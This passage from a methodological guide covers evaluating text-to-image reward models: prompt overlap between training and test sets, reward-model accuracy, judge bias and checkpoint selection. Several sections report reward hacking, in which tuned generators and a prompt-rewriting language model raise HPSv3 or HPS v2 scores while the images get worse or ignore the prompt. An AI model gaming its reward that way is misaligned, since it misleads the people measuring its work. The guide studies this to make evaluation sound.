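To find edited prompts, the evaluator can look for short sequences of words that two prompts have in common. These sequences are called n-grams, where n is the number of words. For a test prompt *t* and a training prompt *r*, a simple measure is

$$C(t, r) = \frac{|G(t) \cap G(r)|}{|G(t)|}$$

Here *G(t)* and *G(r)* are the sets of n-grams in the test prompt and the training prompt. The result is the share of the test prompt's n-grams that also occur in the training prompt. The evaluator calculates this share for every training prompt and keeps the highest value.

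The next table compares four test prompts with the training prompt "a lighthouse made of stained glass, stormy sea, golden hour, highly detailed, 8k", using three-word sequences. The last column leaves out the stock phrases "golden hour", "highly detailed", "intricate details" and "8k".

| Test prompt | Shared sequences | Shared sequences without stock phrases |
|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse made of stained glass, stormy sea, golden hour, highly detailed, 8K. | 11 of 11 | 6 of 6 |
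| a lighthouse made of stained glass, calm sea, golden hour, highly detailed, 8k | 8 of 11 | 4 of 6 |
| stained-glass lighthouse in a storm at sunset, intricate details, 8k | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| a clockwork owl asleep on a library desk, golden hour, highly detailed, 8k | 3 of 11 | 0 of 6 |

The method works well on the prompt with one changed word, which exact matching would miss. But it gives the clockwork owl a higher score than the paraphrased lighthouse, because the owl prompt ends with the same stock phrases as the original. Removing those phrases corrects the owl's score but doesn't help with the paraphrase, which shares no three-word sequence with the original.

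The evaluator therefore has to remove stock phrases before comparing the lists. The evaluator can find them by splitting all the training prompts at the commas and counting the pieces, much as Wang and colleagues did to find common phrases in DiffusionDB. Text from language models has its own stock phrases, such as "The image depicts", which the evaluator also has to remove.

Shorter sequences catch more paraphrases but produce more false matches. With two-word sequences, the paraphrased lighthouse prompt shares "stained glass" with the original, but so would a prompt for a stained-glass window in a cathedral. Three words is a reasonable starting point for prompts of this length. Prompts of four or five words have so few sequences that comparing their individual words is better.

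### Matching by meaning

Paraphrases call for a comparison of meaning. A text encoder is a network that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

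A cosine similarity of 1 means two prompts' embeddings point in the same direction. For each test prompt, the evaluator finds the training prompt with the highest similarity. Comparing 500 test prompts with the 58,960 training prompts of Pick-a-Pic v2 takes about 29 million similarity calculations, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

This method should place the paraphrased lighthouse prompt close to the original, but it can also link prompts that have little to do with each other. Wang and colleagues embedded all of DiffusionDB's prompts with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and mapped the results. Art and photography formed separate regions, and small clusters at the edges often featured artists' names. Two prompts for different subjects in the style of the same illustrator may therefore appear more similar than they should. Removing style words before embedding the prompts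 reduces this problem.

Embeddings can also miss small differences that matter a lot in some tests. "Two red cubes and a blue sphere" and "two blue cubes and a red sphere" contain the same words and will usually get a high similarity score, but they are different questions in a test of whether a generator puts the right colours on the right objects.

The choice of encoder also affects the results. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder, so CLIP embeddings show which prompts are similar in the form the generator receives. But CLIP has the same 75-token limit and was not built to compare texts. It is sensible to run a general-purpose sentence encoder as well, and to read by hand the pairs that only one encoder ranks highly.

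If a study uses a prompt rewriter, the evaluator needs to compare the rewritten prompts as well as the ones users typed. Rewriting may remove a match between two users' short prompts, or give unrelated prompts similar wording. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the user's prompt is "city skyline in visual novel". The final rewritten version describes a futuristic city at dusk, with neon-lit skyscrapers and anime-style characters, and keeps only the phrase "visual novel" from the original.

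### Setting the threshold by reading pairs

No single similarity value separates near-duplicates from other prompts in every dataset, because the values depend on the encoder and the prompts. The evaluator has to read some pairs and decide which are near-duplicates. A workable rule is to call two prompts near-duplicates if one person could have sent both while trying to get the same picture. The paraphrased lighthouse prompt meets this rule, but the clockwork owl prompt doesn't. Two people should label the pairs independently, without seeing the similarity values.

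It is best to sample pairs from the whole range of similarities, because reading only the closest ones doesn't reveal what the method misses. The invented figures below illustrate this for a list of 3,200 test prompts, with 50 pairs read from each similarity band.

| Similarity to closest training prompt | Test prompts | Near-duplicates among the 50 read | Estimated near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
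| 0.95 or more | 100 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 300 | 30 | 180 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 700 | 5 | 70 |
| Below 0.85 | 2,100 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 346 near-duplicates, or about 11% of the list. Counting every prompt above 0.90 would give 400, which includes 124 false matches and leaves out the 70 real ones in the next band. The estimate for the lowest band is uncertain, because finding no near-duplicates in 50 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, which would mean another 120. The evaluator should read more pairs from this band, which is the largest.

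The best threshold depends on its purpose. To estimate overlap, the evaluator can use the bands instead of a single threshold. To build a clean test list, a low threshold such as 0.85 is safer, because throwing away a few hundred harmless prompts is usually better than keeping real near-duplicates.

None of these methods measures same-source overlap. The clockwork owl and lighthouse prompts share no content, so a good matching method should not match them even if the same person wrote both. User IDs are more helpful here because an evaluator can use them to count the test prompts whose writers also wrote training prompts. DiffusionDB, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v1 all have anonymised IDs, but this works only within a dataset, because the IDs in one won't match those in another.

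To compare prompts from two different datasets, the evaluator can train a simple classifier to predict which list a prompt came from, then test it on prompts left out of training. If the lists are equally long and the classifier is right only about half the time, the prompts in both lists are very similar in wording and subject. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because a classifier could easily tell DiffusionDB's comma-separated phrases from the full sentences in HPD v2, even though most of those sentences began as DiffusionDB prompts.

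### Tracing ChatGPT's rewrites in HPD v2

HPD v2 is a hard case for all the text-matching methods. When ChatGPT rewrote the DiffusionDB prompts, it removed or added details other than the style words. One original prompt began "star wars portrait of a robert redford by greg rutkowski", then included the character name Jacen Solo, a sad expression, a biomechanical suit and several art terms. The rewritten prompt describes a digital painting of Solo looking sad in the suit. It omits Redford's name, which was arguably part of the content.

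Exact matching can't connect these two prompts. Of the 15 three-word sequences in the new version, only "a biomechanical suit" occurs in the original. The rewritten prompt for the goddess Isis, which gained the words "regal" and "Egyptian", shares no three-word sequence with its original.

To check whether an HPD v2 prompt shares an original with a prompt in another dataset, such as ImageReward's, the evaluator can work backwards:

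1. Pick out the names and unusual words that are likely to have survived, such as "Jacen Solo" and "biomechanical".
2. Search DiffusionDB for prompts that contain them.
3. Remove prompts that the HPD v2 team would have filtered out. Wu and colleagues excluded those above 0.4 on a score for unsafe content, and DiffusionDB supplies a score of this kind for every prompt.
4. Rank the remaining prompts by embedding similarity and read the closest.
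5. Look for the likely originals in the other dataset.

This often won't identify a single original, because DiffusionDB has 1.8 million prompts and a sentence without style words could describe several of them. If the candidates all come from one user within about an hour, they are probably edits of each other, and any of them would count as a near-duplicate. If they come from different users, the evaluator can only report a possible match.

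An evaluator can also use a language model to rewrite ImageReward's prompts with the instruction that Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT, which they published, and then compare the results with the prompts in HPD v2. Both lists will then have a similar style, which makes the n-gram and embedding comparisons more reliable. The sentences still won't match exactly, because a language model can rewrite the same prompt differently each time.

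For the same reason, exact matching may miss overlap between HPD v2's own lists. If one Discord message supplied both a training prompt and a benchmark prompt, ChatGPT could have turned it into two different sentences. The COCO captions are easier to check, since exact matching should find any that appear in two lists.

### Edited prompts in Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain and colleagues kept exact copies of Pick-a-Pic's validation and test prompts out of its training set, but edited versions could remain.

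A user might type "a lighthouse made of stained glass", then add "stormy sea", and later add "golden hour". If the second version ends up in the test set, the first and third remain in the training set, along with the user's choices between the images generated from them. The application allowed edits at any time, so sequences of edited prompts like this are probably common.

The training set has an average of 8.6 prompts per user. A typical test user may therefore have eight or nine other prompts in it, some of them edits of the test prompt and others on unrelated subjects. Exact matching will find no overlap between these and the test prompt. The evaluator should use the user IDs to collect each test user's training prompts, then apply the n-gram and embedding methods to that small group. Two modestly similar prompts are more likely to be edits of each other if they come from the same user.

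A developer can avoid the problem by removing all the validation and test users from the training data. At 8.6 prompts each on average, 1,000 users would account for about 8,600 prompts, or 23% of the training list. The loss would probably be larger, because people with more prompts had more chances of being selected. Removing only near-duplicates of the validation and test prompts would save most of the data, but leave other prompts that reflect the same people's tastes.

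### A worked example: the first HPS study

In their first study, Wu and colleagues took both the tuning images and the 100 prompts for the human test from DiffusionDB. They don't say whether they kept the tuning prompts out of the test. One can still estimate how many of the 100 prompts were also used in tuning.

The tuning images came from the first million images in DiffusionDB. The team's reward model scored all the images for each prompt. The team added the highest-scoring image to the tuning set if it stood out enough from the others, and used a similar rule to select the lowest-scoring one. Each prompt could therefore supply at most one preferred and one non-preferred image. The final set had 37,572 preferred and 21,108 non-preferred images. The number of different tuning prompts was therefore between 37,572, if every prompt with a non-preferred image also supplied a preferred one,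 and 58,680, if no prompt supplied both.

Suppose the team drew its 100 test prompts at random from a pool of *N* different prompts that included all *D* tuning prompts. The expected number of literal matches is

$$E = 100 \times \frac{D}{N}$$

If the pool was all of DiffusionDB, *N* is 1,819,808 and the expected overlap is between 2.1 and 3.2 prompts. The chance of no overlap would be between 4% and 12%.

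The result is very different if the team drew the test prompts from the same million-image subset. That subset is one fourteenth of DiffusionDB's 14 million images, so it would contain about 130,000 different prompts if the prompts were evenly spread. The expected overlap would then be between 29 and 45 prompts.

The assumption of an even spread could be wrong. If the images are in random order, those from the same prompt will be scattered across the dataset, and the subset will contain many more than 130,000 prompts, though the selection rule limits how many. An image qualified only if its share, after a softmax over the scores for its prompt, was more than 2 divided by the number of images for that prompt. A share can't exceed 1, so every tuning prompt must have had at least three images. Even if all the remaining images in the subset had different prompts, the subset would contain at most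 about 925,000 prompts, and the expected overlap would still be at least four.

| Where the 100 test prompts came from | Different prompts in the pool | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All of DiffusionDB | 1,819,808 | 2 to 3 |
| Million-image subset, prompts spread evenly | About 130,000 | 29 to 45 |
| Million-image subset, as many prompts as possible | About 880,000 to 925,000 | 4 to 7 |

The paper says only that the team sampled the prompts randomly from DiffusionDB. That description best fits sampling from the whole collection, but it doesn't rule out sampling from the subset. The difference matters because three familiar prompts could change the tuned model's 72% result by at most three percentage points, while 45 could change it far more. The overlap would probably also be higher if the team picked random images and used their prompts, since prompts with many images would come up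 more often.

These figures cover only the tuning prompts. The reward model had its own 20,205 training prompts from the same Discord server. Even if all of them were also in DiffusionDB, a random sample of 100 prompts from the whole collection would include about one of them. Near-duplicates would add to both totals, because Discord users often try several versions of a prompt, but the number can't be estimated from the published figures.

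Anyone with the files could replace most of this estimate with a count. Wu and colleagues provide all the images and votes from the human study in their supplementary material, so an evaluator could look up the 100 prompts in DiffusionDB and count how many are in the million-image subset. All 100 would be there if the team sampled from the subset, but only a minority should be if it sampled from the whole collection. The evaluator could then use DiffusionDB's hashed usernames and timestamps to look for earlier and later versions of each test prompt by the same user.

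## Checking the reward model that supplies the score

Many papers present a reward model's average score, or the share of prompts on which the tuned generator's image scores higher, as evidence of human preference. No person looks at the images in these tests, so the result depends on how well the reward model predicts what people would choose. A reward model's accuracy can be overstated in the same ways as a generator's win rate. Its makers may have tuned it on the test data, or tested it on prompts and images from the same source as its training data. Evaluators therefore need to check how both the reward model and the generator were trained and tested.

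### How HPS v2 got its settings

The usual evidence for HPS v2 is its accuracy of 83.3% on the HPD v2 test set, but Wu and colleagues also used that test set to choose the model's training settings. They made HPS v2 by training CLIP further on people's choices. To pick the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and the number of CLIP's layers to adjust, they used Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search in which the results of earlier trials determine which settings to try next. They looked for the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the same 400 prompts and 153,000 choices that produced the 83.3%. In their datasheet they call these choices a validation set, the usual name for data that developers use to pick settings.

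Some of the 83.3% may therefore be luck, as with a checkpoint chosen on the test prompts. The accuracies that Wu and colleagues published for other settings give a rough idea of how much.

| Setting | Chosen value | Accuracy with chosen value | Accuracy with nearby values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, in millionths | 3.3 | 83.27% | 82.93% to 83.19% (2.0 to 7.5) |
| Image layers adjusted | 20 | 83.27% | 82.99% to 83.23% (15 to 30) |
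| Text layers adjusted | 11 | 83.27% | 83.01% to 83.29% (6 to 22) |

The chosen settings beat these alternatives by at most 0.34 percentage points. If that whole gain were luck, the true figure would still be about 82.9%. The paper may not list every setting that was tried, so tuning could have added more than 0.34 points, but HPS v2 leads PickScore by 3.5 points on the same test. Tuning on the test set was a flaw in the procedure, but it probably changed the result very little.

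The comparison was also slightly uneven because only HPS v2 had settings fitted to the HPD v2 test. Kirstain and colleagues did not search over settings for PickScore, and Xu and colleagues tuned ImageReward's settings on their own data. This matters even less to someone using the 400 prompts to compare generators, because a handful of settings can't store much about individual prompts. The sources that HPS v2's training data shares with those prompts are a bigger concern.

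### Accuracy at home and away

If a scorer is much more accurate on its own dataset's test than on other tests, it may be benefiting from training on data from the same dataset. The table's results for the first two tests come from Wu and colleagues, and those for the third come from Kirstain and colleagues.

| Scorer | HPD v2 test | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test (tie-adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
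| HPS v2 | 83.3% (home) | 65.7% | – |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 62.9% | 70.5% (home) |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 65.1% (home) | 61.1% |
| HPS v1 | 77.6% | 61.2% | 66.7% |
| CLIP, before preference training | 65.1% | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| One person predicting another | 78.1% | 65.3% | 68.0% |

The last column uses a different measure. A scorer earns one point for matching the user's label, and half a point if only the label or only the prediction is a tie. Kirstain and colleagues set the threshold for predicting a tie separately for each scorer, using their validation prompts. Random guessing scores 56.8% on this measure, compared with 50% on the other two tests.

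Even the first two columns are hard to compare, because the HPD v2 test contains many easy choices involving images from weak generators such as GLIDE. HPS v2 picks correctly between GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 2.0 98.8% of the time. A rough adjustment is to express each model's gain over CLIP as a percentage of HPS v2's gain on the same test. ImageReward achieves 93% of that gain on its own test but only 49% on the HPD v2 test. PickScore, whose own dataset supplies neither test, achieves 67% on the ImageReward test and 81% on the HPD v2 test.

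This pattern is consistent with ImageReward, HPS v2, or both having an advantage on the test from their own dataset. HPS v2 leads ImageReward by 9.3 points on the HPD v2 test and by 0.6 on ImageReward's. The smaller lead is about 38 of 6,399 comparisons, too few to establish that either scorer is better there. Repeat measurements of a single scorer differ by more than that. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists PickScore at 61.6% on the ImageReward test, 1.3 points below the figure from Wu and colleagues.

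### What else could explain the leads

HPS v2 and PickScore had nearly the same training. Both started from the same size of CLIP and trained for 4,000 steps in batches of 128 comparisons, or about 512,000 comparisons in total, with almost equal learning rates. The amount of training therefore can't explain much of HPS v2's 3.5-point lead on the HPD v2 test. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the annotators, the images and the prompts.

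The annotators are a plausible cause. Wu and colleagues hired people and gave them written rules, including one to rank a clearly more attractive image above a distorted or blurry one, even if the worse-looking image matched the prompt better. Annotators following these rules labelled both the training and the test images. PickScore was trained on judgments from users who had no such rules and had requested the images themselves.

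The reward model also seems to be more accurate on images from sources in its training data. HPS v2 was trained on images from four generators and on COCO photographs, and its test set adds five new generators. Wu and colleagues published the model's accuracy for every pair of sources and how often two annotators agreed. The averages below come from those figures.

| Images compared | HPS v2's accuracy | Agreement between two annotators |
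|---|---|---|
| Both from sources in the training data | 76.9% | 66.3% |
| Both from new generators | 75.1% | 71.6% |

People found the choices between images from new generators easier, but HPS v2 did slightly worse on them. Much of the shortfall comes from one generator, VQGAN+CLIP. Without it, HPS v2's margin over the annotators' agreement would still be smaller for new generators (about 7 points) than for familiar sources (nearly 11 points).

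ImageReward's 2.2-point lead over PickScore on the ImageReward test could come entirely from the choice of network, and may have little to do with being tested on its own dataset. ImageReward uses BLIP and PickScore uses CLIP, which are different image-and-text networks. When Xu and colleagues trained a CLIP version of ImageReward on the same data, its accuracy was 62.98%, almost identical to PickScore's 62.9%. The amount of data mattered less, since doubling the number of training prompts from about 4,000 to 8,000 added 0.4 points with BLIP and 1.1 with CLIP.

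The ImageReward test isn't fully independent of HPS v2 either, because its prompts and most of HPS v2's come from DiffusionDB. If both teams had sampled DiffusionDB at random, HPS v2's training data would contain rewritten versions of about 20 of the 466 test prompts. Perfect accuracy on those 20 would raise HPS v2's overall accuracy by about 1.5 points, more than its lead over ImageReward. The real effect is probably far smaller, since the two datasets pair the same prompt with different images.

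PickScore's lead on the Pick-a-Pic test is also uncertain because the test has only 500 comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues report 70.5 ± 0.142, but that margin covers only the variation between three training runs. The choice of which 500 comparisons to test on gives a standard error of about 2 points, so PickScore's 3.8-point lead over HPS v1 could be considerably larger or smaller on another sample. PickScore also had far more training data than HPS v1.

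### A test set that a scorer helped to filter

A scorer can also influence the labels people later test it on. *HPSv3++* (2026) introduces a successor to HPSv3 and a preference dataset with separate labels for how well an image follows the prompt and how good it looks. After people had labelled the pairs, HPSv3 and a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, judged them too, and the developers deleted any pair where both models disagreed with the human label.

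The filter removed about 50,000 of 145,000 prompt-following pairs and 47,000 of 164,000 aesthetic pairs, all of them pairs where HPSv3 disagreed with the human label. On the test pairs, which were drawn from the remainder, HPSv3's accuracy is 73.3% for prompt-following and 74.5% for aesthetics. If the filter removed test pairs at the same rate as the rest, HPSv3 matched the original human labels only about 48% and 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Some of the deleted labels were surely mistakes, but with so many disagreements removed, the test can't measure how often HPSv3 disagrees with people.

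The new scorer's results on other tests are mixed. It beats HPSv3 by 9.8 points on the HPD v3 test, whose training data it also used, and by 5.5 points on GenAI-Bench, an outside test. On the ImageReward test it scores 66.0%, slightly below the 66.8% that Su and colleagues report for HPSv3. The new scorer may be better suited to images from recent generators, as its developers argue, but not better at predicting preferences in general.

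### Using related reward models for training and judging

The most direct problem arises when a developer tunes a generator to raise a reward model's score and then reports that same score as the result. Suppose the score is the sum of quality as people see it, *q*, and an error, *e*. Tuning can raise the score through either part. The gain that a judge reports is then roughly

$$\text{reported gain} = \Delta q + \lambda\,\Delta e$$

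where *λ* is the share of the exploited error that the judge has in common with the reward model used for tuning. As an invented example, take a gain of 1.0 points, of which 0.4 is real improvement and 0.6 is error. The original reward model reports the full 1.0. A judge with half the same errors reports 0.7, and a judge with none of them reports 0.4. Using new prompts doesn't solve this, because the judge brings its errors to every prompt.

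VQGAN+CLIP may be an example. It adjusts an image step by step until CLIP rates it a good match for the prompt, and HPS v2 is itself a modified CLIP. On the concept-art prompts of the HPS v2 benchmark, VQGAN+CLIP scores 26.53, level with DALL·E 2 at 26.54 and well above another older generator, FuseDream, at 25.15. Yet in the HPD v2 test, HPS v2's choices between VQGAN+CLIP and FuseDream images matched people's preferences only 51.5% of the time, probably because some of CLIP's errors survived the preference training.

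Reward models with different names can be poor checks on each other. HPSv3's dataset includes most of the prompts in HPS v2's dataset, and HPSv3++ starts from a version of HPSv3. PickScore and HPS v2 were trained on different annotators' preferences but share a starting network. An evaluator should compare the training data, annotators and starting networks before calling two reward models independent.

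Wu and colleagues used HPS v1 to select the tuning images for their first generator, and gave this as one reason for not evaluating the generator with HPS v1. They later evaluated it with HPS v2, and tuning raised its score by between 0.54 and 0.58 on the three styles with rewritten DiffusionDB prompts, but by only 0.33 on the COCO photo prompts. HPS v2 is a better choice than HPS v1 would have been, but it still shares DiffusionDB as a source with the tuning images. The smaller gain on photo prompts would be expected if part of the improvement were specific to DiffusionDB, though tuning may simply have improved photographs less.

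Experiments with language models suggest that the size of this effect varies a lot. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or LLaMA 3.3, then had the same large models judge the students against each other. Their leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student, the one trained on its text. If each student has a win rate of 60% under its own judge and 40% under the other, the score is 20%.

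Averaged over two benchmarks, the score was between 16% and 28% in four of the six pairings and close to zero in the two that compared GPT-4o with LLaMA 3.3. But the score only detects differences between judges, so a bias shared by GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 would not appear in it. The mechanism also differs from reward tuning, because the student models were trained to imitate text rather than to raise a score. These results are a reason to check related judges, but they can't be used to calculate a correction for image generators.

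### When HPSv3 and Gemini disagreed

Lim and Gandelsman (2026) test this more directly with images in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*. They left the generators' weights unchanged and trained a language model to choose the settings for each prompt. In separate runs, the language model controlled the prompt's wording at each denoising stage, a negative prompt listing things to avoid, the guidance scale (how strongly the prompt steers the image), or the noise schedule.

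In one set of runs, the language model's reward was the HPSv3 score. Lim and Gandelsman then compared the results with the generators' default settings on 240 user requests kept out of training. They used HPSv3 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges, and asked Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, to consider both appearance and faithfulness to the prompt. The table gives win rates over the default settings.

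| Generator and trained setting | Judged by HPSv3 | Judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, prompt | 65.4% | 37.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, negative prompt | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, guidance scale | 63.3% | 42.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, noise schedule | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev, prompt | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev, negative prompt | 42.5% | 65.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev, guidance scale | 65.0% | 47.4% |
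| FLUX.1-dev, noise schedule | 65.8% | 57.9% |

In four of the eight runs, the win rate was above 50% according to HPSv3 and below 50% according to Gemini. The FLUX.1-dev guidance result is close enough to 50% to be chance, but the other three are not. The largest gap between the two models' win rates came from rewriting the prompts for FLUX.1-dev. HPSv3 gave those images a 67.5% win rate, but Gemini rated them worse than the default in most cases, so a paper that reported only the HPSv3 figure would miss the disagreement.

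Lim and Gandelsman trace the disagreement to HPSv3's high scores for attractive images that ignore part of the prompt. For one prompt, which asked for a black-and-white photograph of a White House hallway, HPSv3 gave a colour image 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. A language model that can rewrite prompts can exploit this by leaving out details that make a picture less striking. Su and colleagues saw a similar problem after tuning a generator's weights with HPSv3. When the prompt called for a flat vector logo on a white background, the tuned generator produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one.

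### Comparing the scores with human votes

Lim and Gandelsman used Gemini, not people, to judge the runs trained on HPSv3. Their user study covered prompt schedules trained with Gemini as the reward. In 511 judgements, 13 people compared these schedules with the default settings of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and with SAP, an earlier method that changes the prompt during denoising. The prompts included ordinary user requests and contradictory scenes, such as a dragon blowing water.

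| Prompts and rival | Gemini (training reward) | HPSv3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory scenes, SAP | 64.6% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Contradictory scenes, default | 66.5% | 60.1% | 59.5% |
| User requests, SAP | 62.7% | 56.7% | 54.3% |
| User requests, default | 60.1% | 52.1% | 55.8% |

Here Gemini's win rates are 4 to 11 points above people's in all four comparisons, while HPSv3's are within 4 points. With about 130 votes per comparison, any single gap could be due to chance, but four in the same direction are less likely to be. Gemini's win rates overstated the gain when Gemini was the training reward, and HPSv3's apparently did so when the roles were reversed. Whether a scorer was the training reward may therefore matter as much as its general accuracy.

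In the HPSv3++ study, the developers tuned Qwen-Image once with HPSv3 and once with HPSv3++, keeping everything else the same. Twelve annotators compared the two versions' images for 100 prompts and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. The choice of reward model clearly affected the images people saw. But the comparison didn't include the untuned generator, so it doesn't show whether tuning with HPSv3 improved the images or made them worse.

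Adding more reward models helps only if they have different weaknesses. Su and colleagues tested whether reward models score a correct caption above an incorrect one for the same image. On a test of object positions, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 scored the correct caption higher between 50% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing. If tuning made a generator worse at placing objects, all three could miss it, and their agreement would look like evidence that the tuning had worked.

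HPSv3 did much better on that test, at 85.9%. Su and colleagues say it was built from Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 97.0%, and they conclude that preference training damaged HPSv3's understanding of images. Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 from the older Qwen2-VL, so part of the gap could come from the difference between versions. However, Su and colleagues saw the same kind of decline when they trained Qwen3-2B on preferences themselves.

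### When removing matched prompts raised the score

Overlap between a reward model's training data and its test data doesn't always inflate its score. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two text reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. The benchmark's maintainers then told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test. The team removed the matching pairs from the largest affected part of the data and retrained both models.

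| RewardBench category | Smaller model, before and after | Larger model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 92.5 → 93.1 | 93.8 → 94.3 |
| Chat | 95.8 → 94.7 | 95.8 → 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 87.3 → 88.4 | 91.4 → 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 → 92.7 | 92.0 → 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 → 96.7 | 96.1 → 98.1 |

Both models' overall scores rose by about half a point after the matched prompts were removed, although each model's score fell in one category. This suggests that the matched prompts had not been inflating the overall scores. The team suspects that the preferences in the deleted pairs conflicted with those that RewardBench rewards. Only the prompts matched, not the answers, so training on them wouldn't necessarily help a reward model pick the better of the benchmark's answers. Image preference data is similar, because even when a test prompt appears in the training data, the images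 being scored usually don't.

The first clean-up cut the number of matching training prompts from 5,402 to 445, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell only from 673 to 460, because many of the deleted prompts had matched the same few test prompts. The team then removed the remaining matches, and the scores hardly changed.

An evaluator who finds test prompts in an image scorer's training data therefore shouldn't subtract a fixed amount for each match. If the training data and code are public, the best check is to retrain the scorer without the matched prompts and see whether its accuracy changes. Comparing the scorer's accuracy on matched and unmatched test prompts takes less compute. Preferably, people should agree equally often on the image comparisons in both groups, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of overlap.

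## Checking how the reported checkpoint was chosen

During reward tuning, the reward model's score can keep rising after the images have begun to get worse, so the developer has to decide which checkpoint to report. An evaluator needs to know how many checkpoints the developer compared, which prompts were used, and who or what judged the checkpoints.

### Why training has to stop somewhere

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that when a generator was tuned to raise its HPS v2 score, the score kept rising, but the images became severely over-saturated at around step 160. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as optimising an imperfect substitute for a goal in a way that worsens performance on the real goal.

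A second scorer can detect some of the decline. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training reward and PickScore, which wasn't used in training, rose together at first, but PickScore later levelled off or fell. The generator had begun adding people to scenes that didn't call for them and drifting towards an anime style when the prompt didn't ask for realism.

Tuning directly on preference pairs has a similar problem. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran Diffusion-DPO, the standard method for this, for longer than usual. The HPS v2 and PickScore results rose early, then levelled off or declined, and the images developed saturation and texture artefacts. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator to widen the gap between its error on the rejected image and its error on the preferred one. The generator can do this by getting worse at both, as long as its error on the rejected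 image grows faster. When Fu and colleagues limited this effect, the scores settled at a higher level instead of falling.

Stopping training early is the simplest defence. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that this avoids the collapse without addressing its cause. Early stopping also makes the result depend on when training stops, so the stopping rule becomes part of the method.

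### The stopping rules in use

Developers use at least five rules, and sometimes more than one in the same paper.

| Checkpoint reported | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| A step number fixed in advance | Adds no luck from choosing, but may stop a method too early or too late |
| The best on separate validation prompts | Finds a good checkpoint and leaves the test score unbiased |
| The best on the test prompts | Finds a good checkpoint but overstates its score |
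| The first to reach a target score on the test prompts | Allows comparisons at equal scores, but luck can bring the crossing forward |
| The last that still looks sound | Depends on who looked, at which images, and what else they knew |

Methods that train on preference pairs often use a fixed number of steps. Fu and colleagues train for 2,000 steps with 2,048 pairs per step. *Arena as Offline Reward* (2026) uses the same settings and says it copied them from Diffusion-DPO to keep the comparison fair.

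The same number of steps can mean very different amounts of training. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) also stops at 2,000 steps but uses 128 pairs per step, so its generator trains on about 256,000 pairs, counting repeats, instead of 4.1 million. A method that learns quickly may also peak long before step 2,000. Lu and colleagues show their SDXL model after 200 and 400 steps beside a Diffusion-DPO model trained for 2,000. This comparison is informative about efficiency, but a reader would need scores at other steps to know whether step 400 was chosen in advance or because it scored best.

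Even with a fixed step number, developers can still use the test prompts to choose other settings. Fu and colleagues plot how their results vary with their main setting, using the same HPS v2 prompts as for their headline results. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they set it to 0.9 for two of the methods and 0.2 for the third. Using the same prompts for both purposes is probably harmless here, because the curves are nearly flat around the best values. They also give a way to choose the setting from the training loss, without test prompts.

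### Choosing on separate prompts

Kirstain and colleagues chose PickScore's checkpoint by measuring accuracy on separate validation prompts every 100 steps. Because they chose from about 40 checkpoints, the selected checkpoint's validation accuracy was probably inflated by chance. The 70.5% accuracy they report doesn't have this bias, because they measured it on the test prompts.

*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), a study of a model whose outputs a program runs and renders as images, follows the same approach. The developers compared six checkpoints on 150 development items. They chose the one from step 100, which was best on all the main measures, before running the final test on 945 other items. The development set was less than a sixth the size of the final one, so keeping the two separate left most of the items for the final test.

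Some image studies report their results on a validation set. *ToPO* (2026) gives scores on 500 Pick-a-Pic validation prompts, and Tamboli and colleagues also test on Pick-a-Pic's validation set. This is a problem only if someone also used those prompts to make choices, so a reader has to check the rest of the paper for such choices. Tamboli and colleagues, for example, compare their method with seven other ways of labelling the training pairs. The winning version's results in that comparison are identical to its headline results, so both used the same prompts. If they settled on the design after seeing the comparison, the headline figures may partly reflect luck.

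### Choosing on the test prompts

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe their checkpoint selection procedure unusually clearly in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. Reward tuning tends to make a generator produce near-identical images for a prompt, and they wanted to preserve variety. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with automatic rewards on two tasks: GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear with the right properties and positions, and drawing legible text.

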